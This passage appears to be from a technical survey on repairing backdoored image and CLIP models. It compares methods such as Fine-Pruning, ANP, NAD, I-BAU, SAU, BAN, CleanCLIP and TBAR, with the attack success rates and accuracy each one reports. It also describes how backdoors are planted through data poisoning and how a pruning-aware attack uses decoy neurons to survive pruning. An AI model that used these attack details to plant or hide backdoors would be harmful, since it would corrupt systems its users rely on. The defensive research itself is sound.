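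Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate weakens the backdoor more but also lowers clean accuracy (CA) more. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, measured this trade-off on a ResNet-18 with a Blend backdoor, using 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. The model started with an ASR of 100% and a CA of 94.82%. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 left an ASR of 47.17% and a CA of 92.12%. At 0.02, the ASR was 10.20% and the CA 88.98%.

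The better learning rate depends on how common triggers are and how much harm each one does. If 10 pictures in 10,000 carry the trigger, the higher learning rate prevents three or four more hijacked answers but causes about 314 more ordinary errors. That would be a bad trade-off for sorting holiday photographs, but perhaps a good one for a face-recognition door lock.

### Fine-Pruning: cutting dormant neurons

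If the backdoor relies on neurons that clean images don't activate, the defender can remove those neurons. Fine-Pruning runs clean images through the network, records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. It stops when accuracy on clean images has fallen too far, then fine-tunes the remaining network.

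Liu and colleagues observed three phases of pruning. The first neurons pruned respond to neither clean nor triggered images, so removing them changes nothing. The next ones respond only to the trigger, and removing them sharply lowers the ASR. After that, pruning removes neurons that the network needs for clean images. In their three networks, the ASR dropped sharply only after they had pruned 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons.

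They also built an attack against pruning. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its dormant neurons, and plants the backdoor in the smaller network, where it has to share neurons with the ordinary task. The attacker then puts the pruned neurons back as decoys, with their biases lowered to keep them dormant. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys first. On the face-recognition network, CA had fallen below 23% by the time pruning affected the backdoor. But fine-tuning on clean pictures does affect the backdoor, because it shares neurons with the ordinary task.

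Fine-Pruning combines pruning and fine-tuning so that each makes up for the other's weakness. The face-recognition network was a DeepID model trained on photographs of 1,283 people, with sunglasses as the trigger. Fine-Pruning cut its ASR from 100% to 0% and left its CA at 97.8%. With the pruning-aware attack, the ASR fell from 99.8% to 0%. On the traffic-sign detector, a Faster R-CNN, the ASR fell from 99.1% to 28.8%, and CA rose from 84.9% to 87.3%. Any wrong label counted as a success for the attack on the detector, which makes the backdoor harder to remove.

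The method depends on the last convolutional layer having neurons that the ordinary task doesn't need. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, tried it on WRN-16-1, a small ResNet variant, and the ASR of a BadNets backdoor was still 99.73% afterward. They suspect that the layer has so few neurons that the backdoor and the ordinary task share most of them.

### Adversarial Neuron Pruning: cutting sensitive neurons

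Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks for the backdoor in every layer, using the errors a network makes when its neurons are slightly changed. Wu and Wang changed each neuron's weights and bias by a small factor, choosing the changes that caused the most errors on clean pictures. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under changes of the same size, and most of their wrong answers were the target class even though no picture had a trigger, probably because the changes activate the dormant backdoor neurons.

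ANP gives each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights w, and solves

min over m of [ α·L(m·w, b) + (1 − α)·max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b) ]

where L is the average loss on the clean pictures, b stands for the biases, and δ and ξ are the relative changes to weights and biases, each between −ε and ε. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging changes. The outer minimisation then adjusts the masks so that the network is accurate both without the changes (the first term) and with them (the second). With ε = 0.4, the changes can raise a neuron's weights to 1.4 times their original size if its mask is 1, but only to 0.4 times if its mask is 0. Lowering the masks of the neurons that cause the errors therefore reduces the second term. At the end, ANP removes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged.

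A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so ANP has only 4,810 masks to learn, which is why 500 clean images can be enough. Wu and Wang tested ANP on CIFAR-10 against six attacks, averaging five runs for each. Average ASR across the attacks fell from 97.6% to 1.2%, and average CA fell from 94.0% to 92.5%. For the Blend backdoor, ASR fell from 100% to 0.46% and CA from 94.82% to 93.44%, which is much better than either fine-tuning result.

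The result for Blend depended on the settings, though. Wu and Wang normally used one optimisation step to find the changes at each round. With ten steps, the ASR was 31.34%. With one step and a smaller ε of 0.1, it was 65.19%. Both repairs failed, but their CA was 94.28% and 93.62%, slightly higher than in the successful one. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only CA, so they might well choose one of the settings that failed. Wu and Wang suggest choosing the settings on a known attack, such as a BadNets backdoor that the defender plants for practice. In their tests, a trade-off weight α chosen this way also worked against Blend.

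### Neural Attention Distillation: copying a fine-tuned teacher

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) changes which parts of a picture the neurons respond to, without removing any neurons. A convolutional layer produces one number per channel at each position in the picture. Adding up the squares of these numbers at each position gives an attention map, which shows where the layer responds most strongly. In a backdoored network, a triggered picture produces a map concentrated on the trigger.

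The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on clean pictures. This copy, the teacher, then stays fixed while the original network, the student, trains on the same pictures with the loss

cross-entropy(S(x), y) + β·Σₗ ‖ A(Tₗ)/‖A(Tₗ)‖ − A(Sₗ)/‖A(Sₗ)‖ ‖

The first term is the usual classification loss of the student S. In the second, A(Tₗ) and A(Sₗ) are the attention maps of the teacher and the student after the l-th group of layers. Dividing each map by its length ensures that the term compares only the maps' shapes. The weight β sets how strongly the loss penalizes differences between the student's maps and the teacher's.

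Li and colleagues gave NAD 5% of the training data (2,500 images for CIFAR-10) and tested it on WRN-16-1 against five attacks on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.04% to 7.22%, and average clean accuracy (CA) fell from 83.50% to 80.83%. ASR fell to 4.77% for BadNets and 4.04% for Blend, but remained at 19.63% for the Trojan Attack. With 1% of the training data, the average ASR after NAD was 35.93%.

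This works surprisingly well, given that the teacher is itself only a fine-tuned network and plain fine-tuning left an average ASR of 37.36%. Li and colleagues think the attention map helps because it combines all channels, so training can also affect backdoor neurons that clean images barely activate. In a BadNets experiment that fits this explanation, the ASR was 3.81% when the student matched the teacher's attention maps and 98.44% when it matched the raw channel outputs.

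Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack, which a defender can't do without knowing the attack. They also offer a rule that needs no trigger, which is to raise β until CA falls below an acceptable level. Raising β requires some care, since a value of 50,000 cut one network's accuracy by more than half.

ARGD, a successor to NAD, also uses the relations between different attention maps. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports an ASR up to 94.85% lower than NAD's across six attacks, and a CA up to 3.23% higher.

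### I-BAU: training against one stand-in trigger

The next two repairs work on the input. They search for a perturbation that could play the part of the unknown trigger and train the network to withstand it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, write the task as

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n)·Σᵢ loss(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner step looks for a single pattern δ, no larger than C, that causes as many errors as possible when added to all n clean pictures. The outer step changes the weights so that the network classifies the pictures correctly in spite of the pattern. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern separately for each class, but this search only has to push pictures away from their correct labels. It therefore needs no list of suspected targets and can also deal with several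 backdoors at once.

Simply alternating the two steps produced an ASR that varied greatly between runs. One reason is that the worst pattern changes when the weights change. The method, I-BAU, therefore corrects the gradient in each outer step by estimating how the pattern would respond to the change in weights. This corrected gradient, which sets the direction of the step, is the "implicit hypergradient" in the paper's title.

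Zeng, Chen and colleagues tested I-BAU on a simplified VGG network with 5,000 clean pictures and a poisoning rate of 20%. These are the results for two of the attacks:

| Dataset and attack | CA before | CA after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 84.94% | 83.35% | 98.28% | 12.30% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 84.82% | 82.30% | 99.78% | 12.96% |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 97.69% | 99.38% | 99.18% | 3.32% |
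| GTSRB, Blend | 97.44% | 98.89% | 99.91% | 5.01% |

The CIFAR-10 results may be better than they look, because the paper counts an ASR near 10%, the target class's share of the pictures, as successful removal. On GTSRB, CA rose because the network had 5,000 more pictures to learn from.

I-BAU is fast and needs little data. It took about seven seconds on average to bring the ASR below 20%, compared with about 80 seconds for NAD. With only 100 clean CIFAR-10 images, it cut the ASR of a Trojan Attack backdoor from 99.96% to 4.00%, but CA fell from 84.92% to 76.9%. On a network with seven triggers, each with a different target, it cut the average ASR from 98.37% to 12.96%, and CA again dropped by more than eight points.

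### SAU: perturbations that fool both models

I-BAU searches for one pattern that works on every image, which suits a patch better than a warp or an Input-Aware trigger. Searching for a separate perturbation for each image would cover those triggers too, but it also finds many perturbations unrelated to the backdoor, and training against all of them lowers accuracy. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) narrows the search.

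Wei and colleagues define a shared adversarial example as a perturbed picture that fools the backdoored model and the repaired model into the same wrong answer. Every triggered picture on which the attack still works after the repair is one of these. For example, both models might classify a truck stamped with the trigger as "bird". Wei and colleagues prove that the ASR on the clean set cannot exceed the share of pictures that an attacker can turn into shared adversarial examples. For pictures on which the trigger never worked, any perturbation that fools the repaired model counts. The proof assumes that the trigger is within the range of perturbations the search allows.

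The method, SAU, starts with two copies of the backdoored model and repairs one of them. It minimises the average over the clean pictures of

λ₁·loss(f_θ(x), y) − λ₂·log(1 − p(ỹ | x + ε*))

where ε* is the perturbation that maximises

λ₃·(average loss of the two models on x + ε) − λ₄·JS(the two models' outputs on x + ε)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, so the inner step looks for a perturbation that makes both models give the same wrong answer. In the outer step, ỹ is the backdoored model's wrong answer to the perturbed picture, and p is the probability the repaired model gives that answer. Training lowers this probability while keeping the repaired model accurate on clean pictures. If the backdoored model classifies the perturbed picture correctly, the second term is omitted.

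Wei and colleagues tested SAU on a variant of ResNet-18 with 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, SAU lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets from 95.03% to 1.53% and clean accuracy (CA) from 91.32% to 89.31%. For Blend, ASR fell from 99.92% to 6.14% and CA from 93.47% to 90.96%. On TinyImageNet, Blend's ASR fell from 99.71% to 0.06% and CA from 56.03% to 50.30%.

When the repaired models stopped predicting the target label, they did not always predict the correct one. Of the pictures with the Blend trigger, the CIFAR-10 model classified only 64.89% correctly after repair, and the TinyImageNet model only 25.27%, half its accuracy on clean pictures. This fits the training objective, whose second term trains the model to avoid the backdoored answer but not to give the correct one.

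SAU worked against WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed on TinyImageNet. SAU's search allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.2. WaNet's largest pixel change per image averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10 but 0.348 on TinyImageNet, so the TinyImageNet trigger was outside the search range. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no sure way to set this limit.

### BAN: fine-tuning under neuron noise

BAN returns to the sensitive neurons of ANP but retrains them instead of removing them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, compute the same kind of damaging changes δ and ξ to the weights and biases, which they call neuron noise, and minimise

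L(w, b) + λ·L((1 + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)

over the weights and biases, with λ = 0.5. The noise wakes up the backdoor neurons, so that clean pictures start to get the target label. The second term penalises those errors. Training can therefore reach neurons that stay dormant during plain fine-tuning.

Xu and colleagues used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with clean images amounting to 5% of the training data. They also ran plain fine-tuning with the same settings but without the noise term, to isolate the effect of the noise. The Bpp attack slightly reduces the number of colours in an image.

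| Attack | ASR before | ASR, plain fine-tuning | ASR, BAN | CA before | CA, BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.41% | 87.81% | 1.97% | 93.37% | 92.06% |
| Blend | 100.00% | 99.99% | 4.10% | 94.60% | 92.72% |
| WaNet | 99.37% | 1.10% | 0.91% | 93.57% | 92.05% |
| Input-Aware | 97.88% | 0.46% | 1.48% | 93.17% | 92.78% |
| Bpp | 99.93% | 4.46% | 2.58% | 94.29% | 92.54% |

The noise was needed to remove the backdoors from the two oldest attacks, but it hardly helped with the three newer ones, which plain fine-tuning had already removed. Evidently, a backdoor can be easy to remove even if its trigger is hard to see or reconstruct. The paper's tests on TinyImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet cover only WaNet, Input-Aware and Bpp. BAN brought the ASR below 3% in all six cases, but so did plain fine-tuning, so these tests give little evidence about whether the noise helps on larger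 datasets.

Because the repair reduces accuracy somewhat, Xu and colleagues recommend first checking whether the model has a backdoor. Their detector applies the noise to the suspect model, keeps only the late-layer features that matter least for correct answers, and checks whether the wrong answers are concentrated in one class. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, it flagged 98 of 100 backdoored models and none of 20 clean ones.

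### CleanCLIP and RoCLIP: repairs for image-text models

In CLIP, a backdoor associates the trigger with a caption. Fine-tuning on clean image-caption pairs with CLIP's ordinary loss barely weakens that association. In *CleanCLIP*'s experiments, a BadNets backdoor still had an ASR of 99.8% after such fine-tuning.

CleanCLIP adds a second loss that treats pictures and captions separately. It makes a distorted copy of each picture and trains the image network to give the copy nearly the same embedding as the original and a different one from other pictures. It does the same with slightly reworded captions in the text network. The image network then has to rely on what a picture shows, whatever its caption. The total is

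λ₁·(CLIP loss) + λ₂·(loss within pictures and within captions)

Both parts are necessary. The second loss alone cut the attack success rate of BadNets to 0.9%, but accuracy fell by about a third because the image and caption embeddings moved apart.

CleanCLIP trained its own CLIP models, with a ResNet-50 as the image network, on 3 million captioned pictures, 1,500 of them poisoned. It then fine-tuned them on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs and measured zero-shot classification on ImageNet-1K. In the clean-label attack, the trigger appears only on pictures whose captions already mention the target, bananas.

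| Attack | CA before | CA after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 19.06% | 18.10% | 99.94% | 10.46% |
| Blend | 18.33% | 18.14% | 99.45% | 9.8% |
| WaNet | 18.83% | 18.69% | 99.17% | 0.1% |
| Clean-label | 19.33% | 18.99% | 83.58% | 11.08% |

These models are much weaker than the public CLIP, so CleanCLIP was also tested on the public model after a BadNets backdoor was planted in it. With 250,000 clean pairs, CleanCLIP reduced the ASR, here the share of triggered images classified as "banana", from 94.6% to 17%. CA fell from 58.4% to 57%.

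The number and source of the clean pairs also matter. With 10,000 pairs instead of 100,000, the ASR was 53% for BadNets and still close to zero for WaNet. When the clean pairs came from MSCOCO, the ASR was 29.31% for BadNets and 0% for Blend. When they came from SBU Captions, it was 2.5% for BadNets and 19.74% for Blend. MSCOCO therefore worked better against Blend and SBU Captions against BadNets, and a defender would have had no way to tell in advance which to use. CA fell to about 15% with both collections.

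Someone who needs CLIP only for a fixed set of classes can use a simpler method, which is to fine-tune the image network on labelled images and turn it into an ordinary classifier for those classes. Fine-tuning on 50,000 labelled ImageNet images reduced the ASR to between 0% and 0.17% for all four attacks and raised ImageNet accuracy to about 41%.

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduces RoCLIP, which addresses the same threat while CLIP is being trained instead of repairing the model afterward. Every few epochs (passes through the data), RoCLIP ignores each picture's own caption and pairs the picture with the most similar caption in a large, changing pool of captions from other pictures. It usually matches a clean picture of a deer with another caption about deer. It usually does the same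 for a poisoned picture of a deer captioned as a truck, because early in training the network has not yet learned to connect that picture with trucks. The network therefore never trains on the poisoned pair steadily enough to learn the connection.

Yang and colleagues report that RoCLIP reduced the ASR of backdoor attacks to 0%, with zero-shot accuracy similar to ordinary CLIP's. RoCLIP is applied during training, so someone who downloads a trained model can't use it. CleanCLIP's combined loss, by contrast, is meant for fine-tuning a trained model. In the CleanCLIP paper's experiments, using that loss during the original training on poisoned data left the ASR above 88% for three of the four attacks.

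### Chosen attacks and tuned settings

Researchers who propose a repair method test it on backdoors they planted themselves, so they can measure the ASR exactly and change one part of the method at a time. Their experiments are good evidence that the method can work and of which part makes it work, such as BAN's noise term or NAD's attention maps. The experiments are weaker evidence of how often the method will work for other people, because the researchers also choose the attacks and can see the ASR while they choose the settings.

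Several of the papers make choices of this kind. NAD used a separate β for each attack, and Zeng, Chen and colleagues reported I-BAU's CIFAR-10 results from the point where its CA had dropped about as far as that of the most effective rival method. Matching the drop in CA makes the comparison between methods fair, but a defender with one suspect model has no such signal for when to stop.

Papers may also test competing methods with less suitable settings than their own. In the I-BAU paper, NAD left the GTSRB networks with a CA between 10% and 48%. Zeng, Chen and colleagues attribute this to NAD's default preprocessing, which includes random mirroring. Mirroring is harmless for a picture of a truck but can turn one traffic sign into another, so a user who knew this would switch it off for GTSRB.

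The tests by Wei and colleagues include three of the older repairs, so it is possible to compare the ASR that each one left on CIFAR-10 with the figure from its inventors:

| Repair | BadNets, inventors | BadNets, Wei and colleagues | Blend, inventors | Blend, Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.45% | 4.88% | 0.46% | 84.88% |
| NAD | 4.77% | 2.14% | 4.04% | 97.69% |
| I-BAU | 12.30% | 1.21% | 12.96% | 13.99% |

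The results for BadNets hold up well, but against Blend, two of the three repairs, ANP and NAD, went from near-complete success in their original tests to near-complete failure in those by Wei and colleagues. The tests differ in too many ways to identify the cause. The original ANP and NAD tests used random noise as the Blend trigger, while Wei and colleagues took their triggers and settings from BackdoorBench. The networks and the number of clean images also varied. I-BAU worked against both attacks on CIFAR-10, but on TinyImageNet it left BadNets with an ASR of 98.31%.

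## Experiments on unlearning a backdoor from triggered examples

Once someone catches an attack, the defender can repair the model with triggered pictures as well as clean ones. For example, a filter may stop some triggered pictures, or an inspection of the training data may find poisoned ones. The defender can use these pictures as a forget set to measure the attack success rate (ASR) and target the backdoor directly.

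The most thorough way to remove a backdoor is to delete the poisoned images and retrain the model from scratch. This requires the whole training set, a lot of computation for a model like CLIP, and a complete list of the poisoned images, because any that remain could plant the backdoor again. Machine unlearning methods adjust the trained model instead, and aim for a similar result with less computation. The defender can train the model on triggered images with their correct labels, raise its loss on the triggered images, or subtract a task vector from its weights.

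### Correct labels and gradient ascent

Suppose the attacker labelled a picture of a truck, stamped with the trigger, as "bird". The defender changes the label back to "truck" and continues training. The model still classifies the picture as "bird", so its loss is high, and training changes the weights that respond to the trigger. Training on clean pictures doesn't have this effect on neurons that only the trigger activates.

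Unlearning can work poorly if the defender has to use a substitute for the real trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues computed alternative triggers from backdoored models, then fine-tuned the models on images with those triggers and correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the alternative triggers still had an ASR above 95% after fine-tuning if the original attack was BadNets, Blend or WaNet. For Input-Aware, the ASR fell to about chance on CIFAR-10 but stayed high on CIFAR-100.

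Gradient ascent keeps the attacker's labels and runs the training in reverse. Each step changes the weights θ by

θ ← θ + η·∇loss(f_θ(B(x)), t)

where η is the learning rate, B(x) is a picture with the trigger and t is the target class. Ordinary training has a minus sign in place of the plus and makes the label t more likely. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a method of this kind, BAERASER, which first reconstructs the trigger and then applies gradient ascent with a penalty that limits the loss of accuracy.

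Gradient ascent doesn't require the true labels, but it doesn't teach the model which class to predict instead of the target class. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Shift the Trigger* that plain gradient ascent on text classifiers shifted the trigger to other classes without eliminating it. They reduced the problem with a penalty that adjusts the strength of the ascent. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes this version as more stable but criticizes it for not explicitly removing the trigger's influence. In an image model, such a shift would lower the ASR even though triggered images could still be misclassified, so the tester also needs to measure robust accuracy.

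Unlearning can also impair recognition of the target class. Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing*, measured the activations that triggered pictures produce in a network's later layers, then rescaled the weights there to counteract them. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced the ASR of a white patch from 94.53% to 0% and clean accuracy (CA) from 70.5% to 65.49%, but the network no longer recognised any clean pictures of the target class. After a short round of training on clean and triggered pictures, it recognised 42.07% of the clean target-class pictures, but the ASR rose to 9.79% and CA fell further, to 59.87%.

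Overall CA can easily hide this kind of damage. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so misclassifying every image in one class would lower CA by at most half a percentage point.

### Why gradient ascent overshoots

The usual classification loss for a triggered picture is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the target class. With a working backdoor, p might be 0.99 and the loss 0.01. When p has fallen to 0.01, the loss is 4.6 and the backdoor has practically stopped working. But the loss has no maximum, so gradient ascent keeps lowering p even though the model's answer no longer changes. At a p of 0.0001, for example, the loss is 9.2.

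Gradient ascent also changes the weights faster as it removes the backdoor. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's score for the target class has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that class. Ordinary training shrinks this gradient by raising p toward 1, whereas gradient ascent lowers p, so the gradient grows from 0.01 at p = 0.99 to 0.99 at p = 0.01. The fastest changes therefore come when the backdoor is almost gone, and they can damage weights that the model needs for clean pictures.

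Stopping in time is difficult because the defender doesn't know how high the loss should be. Georgiev, Park and colleagues call this the missing targets problem. The right loss for a picture is the one it would have in a model retrained without the forget set, but the purpose of unlearning is to avoid training that model. The right loss also differs between pictures. Suppose the retrained model would give "bird" a probability of 5% for a stamped aeroplane and 0.01% for a stamped truck. The right losses are 3.0 and 9.2. If gradient ascent reaches them at different times, any stopping point is wrong for at least one picture. According to Georgiev and colleagues, most unlearning methods of this type combine the ascent with ordinary training on the remaining data. This training is meant to protect what the model should remember, but the defender still doesn't know when to stop.

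### TBAR: subtracting the backdoor

Abdelraheem and colleagues avoid the unlimited loss by first training the backdoor in the attacker's direction. Their method, TBAR (Trigger removal by Backdoor ARithmetic), has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the suspect model on triggered pictures with the attacker's target label.
2. Subtract the weights before this fine-tuning from the weights after it. The difference is a task vector that estimates which change in the weights produces the backdoor.
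3. Multiply the vector by a coefficient α and subtract it from the suspect model's weights.

In symbols, with θ_b for the suspect model and θ_b+t for the same model after the extra training,

θ_cleaned = θ_b − α·(θ_b+t − θ_b)

Suppose a model has three weights, (1.0, 0.5, 2.0), and the extra training changes them to (1.0, 0.9, 2.1). The task vector is the difference, (0, 0.4, 0.1). With α = 1.5, the defender subtracts (0, 0.6, 0.15) from the original weights and gets (1.0, −0.1, 1.85). The first weight stays the same because the extra training did not affect it, and the second changes most.

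The defender tries several values of α and chooses one using a small validation set. The choice doesn't have to be very precise. In tests with WaNet, making α 10% larger or smaller than its best value changed CA by less than 0.4 percentage points and barely affected ASR.

TBAR is closely related to gradient ascent. If its fine-tuning were a single plain gradient step, subtracting that step with α = 1 would be exactly one step of ascent. Over many steps, the methods differ. A backdoored model already gives most triggered pictures the target label, so TBAR's fine-tuning starts with a low loss and small gradients, which shrink further as training continues. The subtraction then moves the weights along one straight line, while gradient ascent computes a new direction at every step from a model that may already be losing accuracy.

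Abdelraheem and colleagues found that one or two epochs of gradient ascent on CLIP could match TBAR, but further epochs often caused a sharp drop in clean accuracy. TBAR's results stayed stable with more training, which they attribute to its fixed direction.

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) also describe backdoors as task vectors in *Backdoor Vectors*. They fine-tuned one CLIP model on clean data and another on poisoned data for the same task, then subtracted the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's. Adding a larger multiple of this vector to the clean model sharply raised the ASR while preserving accuracy, and subtracting it weakened the attack. A defender normally lacks the clean model needed to compute this vector, but TBAR estimates a similar one from the suspect model and the forget set.

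### Testing whether the backdoor is separate

Subtraction can remove a backdoor without harming the model only if the vector has little effect on clean pictures. Abdelraheem and colleagues therefore propose that clean and triggered behaviour correspond to separate directions in the space of weights. Write θ₀ for the model before the attack, τ_c for the clean task vector and τ_t for the trigger vector. Their hypothesis is that

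f(x; θ₀ + a·τ_c + b·τ_t) = f(x; θ₀ + a·τ_c) if x is clean

f(x; θ₀ + a·τ_c + b·τ_t) = f(x; θ₀ + b·τ_t) if x has the trigger

for the coefficients a and b. In other words, adding the trigger vector should leave the answers on clean pictures unchanged, and adding the clean vector should leave the answers on triggered pictures unchanged. This property is called weight disentanglement.

The disentanglement error measures departures from it:

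ξ(a, b) = (share of clean pictures on which the model with a·τ_c alone disagrees with the model with both vectors) + (share of triggered pictures on which the model with b·τ_t alone disagrees with the model with both vectors)

The error is 0 if the separation is perfect and 2 if the models disagree on every picture. Abdelraheem and colleagues scaled TBAR's vector until subtracting it brought the ASR to zero, and used the scaled vector as τ_t. They subtracted τ_t from the total weight change between the original CLIP and the backdoored model, and used the remainder as τ_c. The error was low over a wide range of coefficients for BadNets, Blend and WaNet.

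Part of this result follows from the success of the repair. When a and b are both 1, the model with both vectors is the backdoored model, and the model with the clean vector alone is the repaired one. The clean half of the error then only measures how many answers on clean pictures the repair changed. The triggered half is more informative because it is low only if adding the trigger vector alone to the original CLIP reproduces the backdoored model's answers on triggered pictures.

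There is also evidence that a backdoor corresponds to a separate direction in a model's activations. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) computes this direction by averaging the differences in activations between paired pictures with and without the trigger. The paper then uses the direction to intervene in the activations or edit the weights, and reports the reductions in ASR. It doesn't present the method as a defence, because computing the direction requires full knowledge of the trigger.

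However, a backdoor can overlap with useful parts of a model. In language models, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that the backdoor direction overlapped with directions involved in refusing harmful requests. Removing the backdoor direction by itself made the models worse at refusing, so the paper's method protects the refusal directions during the edit.

### Results when the defender knows the trigger

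Abdelraheem and colleagues first tested TBAR on CLIP ViT-B/32 classifiers. They poisoned 3% of the training images and trained only the image encoder. The forget set contained 2,000 separate images with the real trigger and target label. The table gives averages over four runs.

| Dataset and attack | CA before | CA after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397, BadNets | 74.43% | 70.68% | 91.40% | 1.25% |
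| SUN397, Blend | 74.72% | 73.36% | 99.92% | 0.00% |
| SUN397, WaNet | 74.71% | 73.31% | 99.62% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 88.77% | 85.61% | 99.96% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-100, Blend | 88.71% | 85.17% | 99.98% | 0.18% |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | 88.66% | 87.61% | 99.72% | 0.04% |
| ImageNet-1K, BadNets | 67.23% | 63.85% | 93.56% | 1.96% |
| ImageNet-1K, Blend | 67.50% | 66.06% | 99.91% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet-1K, WaNet | 67.64% | 65.77% | 99.86% | 0.00% |

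TBAR removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect in every case and lowered CA by about one to four points. BadNets was the hardest attack to remove on SUN397 and ImageNet-1K, where the ASR also varied most between runs. Its trigger here was a patch of random noise at a random position, so it appeared in many different places across the forget set.

These forget sets contained only correctly identified examples, but a real forget set might include clean pictures by mistake. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that forget sets with a larger share of triggered pictures gave a better trade-off between ASR and CA. *Evaluating Backdoor Unlearning* (Aramandla, 2024) compared several older methods under such conditions. Poisoned Sample Sensitivity depended heavily on correct identification, while Anti-Backdoor Learning, which uses gradient ascent, could work well even with small and inaccurate forget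 sets.

### 1,500 triggered examples against 100,000 clean ones

Abdelraheem and colleagues next planted backdoors in the whole of CLIP, including its text network, by fine-tuning it on 500,000 captioned pictures, 1,500 of which had a trigger and a caption about bananas. To remove the backdoors, they used another 1,500 triggered examples each for TBAR and gradient ascent. For CleanCLIP, the fine-tuning method that also compares pictures with distorted copies, they used 100,000 clean image-caption pairs. They measured accuracy on zero-shot classification of ImageNet-1K.

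| Repair | BadNets CA | BadNets ASR | Blend CA | Blend ASR | WaNet CA | WaNet ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.69% | 84.48% | 61.39% | 99.67% | 61.32% | 93.12% |
| CleanCLIP | 51.41% | 4.11% | 51.02% | 0.05% | 51.09% | 0.04% |
| Gradient ascent | 59.89% | 7.95% | 59.92% | 0.01% | 58.71% | 0.04% |
| TBAR | 59.28% | 0.38% | 60.46% | 0.09% | 60.14% | 0.05% |

TBAR's main advantage over CleanCLIP was higher accuracy after repair. Both methods almost eliminated the Blend and WaNet backdoors, but CleanCLIP lowered CA by about ten points and TBAR by only about one. On BadNets, TBAR also left a lower ASR, 0.38% compared with 4.11%. CleanCLIP also reduced accuracy on other tasks. After the BadNets repair, CIFAR-100 accuracy was 48.38% with CleanCLIP and 63.89% with TBAR, compared with 63.84% before any repair.

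The experiment may overstate how much accuracy CleanCLIP has to sacrifice, because it ran CleanCLIP at its recommended learning rate, ten times TBAR's. In CleanCLIP's own test on a public CLIP model, clean accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, although the attack success rate was still 17%. TBAR also had a forget set, so the comparison doesn't show which method would be better for a defender without one.

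The triggered examples were especially useful against BadCLIP, the attack with an optimised patch. TBAR and gradient ascent removed it, but fine-tuning on clean pairs did not. On the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, for instance, BadCLIP's ASR was 73.63% after CleanCLIP and 0.14% after TBAR.

A larger forget set did not clearly improve TBAR's results against BadNets. Abdelraheem and colleagues conclude that identifying the right thing to unlearn matters more than the amount of data.

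### Using DECREE when the trigger is unknown

A defender who has no triggered examples must make some before using TBAR. Abdelraheem and colleagues obtain a substitute trigger from DECREE, which searches for a small patch that gives unrelated pictures nearly the same embedding. They stamp the patch on clean pictures and check which ImageNet class the backdoored model assigns to them. If the class is "banana", they pair the stamped pictures with captions such as "a photo of a banana" and use these pairs as the forget set.

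The defender can measure the ASR of the substitute trigger but not that of the real one. In the experiments, the real trigger's ASR kept falling after the substitute had stopped working. Abdelraheem and colleagues therefore continue to raise α, typically for ten more steps, unless CA falls below 90% of its earlier value. These are the results on CLIP ViT-B/32, measured with the real triggers:

| Attack | CA, TBAR | ASR, TBAR | CA, gradient ascent | ASR, gradient ascent |
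|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 60.29% | 0.33% | 60.41% | 8.30% |
| Blend | 55.56% | 0.90% | 56.92% | 76.40% |
| WaNet | 56.85% | 0.64% | 60.22% | 35.67% |

TBAR surprisingly worked against Blend and WaNet, even though the substitute trigger was a patch and the real triggers were an overlay and a warp that cover the whole picture. The substitute's effect on the model was evidently similar enough to the real trigger's. However, removing Blend with the substitute reduced CA by nearly six points, almost to the permitted limit, compared with less than one point with the real trigger. Gradient ascent was much less reliable with the substitute triggers than with the real ones.

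The target class was difficult to identify for an attack called SIG, whose trigger is a pattern of faint stripes. The backdoored model classified pictures with DECREE's patch as "television", but so did the original CLIP, so this result reflected an existing bias. Abdelraheem and colleagues compared the two models' scores for each class and found the largest change in "banana", the real target. With the target corrected, TBAR reduced the ASR from 99.01% to 5.43%, and gradient ascent reduced it to 3.01%. The comparison requires a clean version of the model, which a defender may be able to download for CLIP but not for a model that originated with the attacker.

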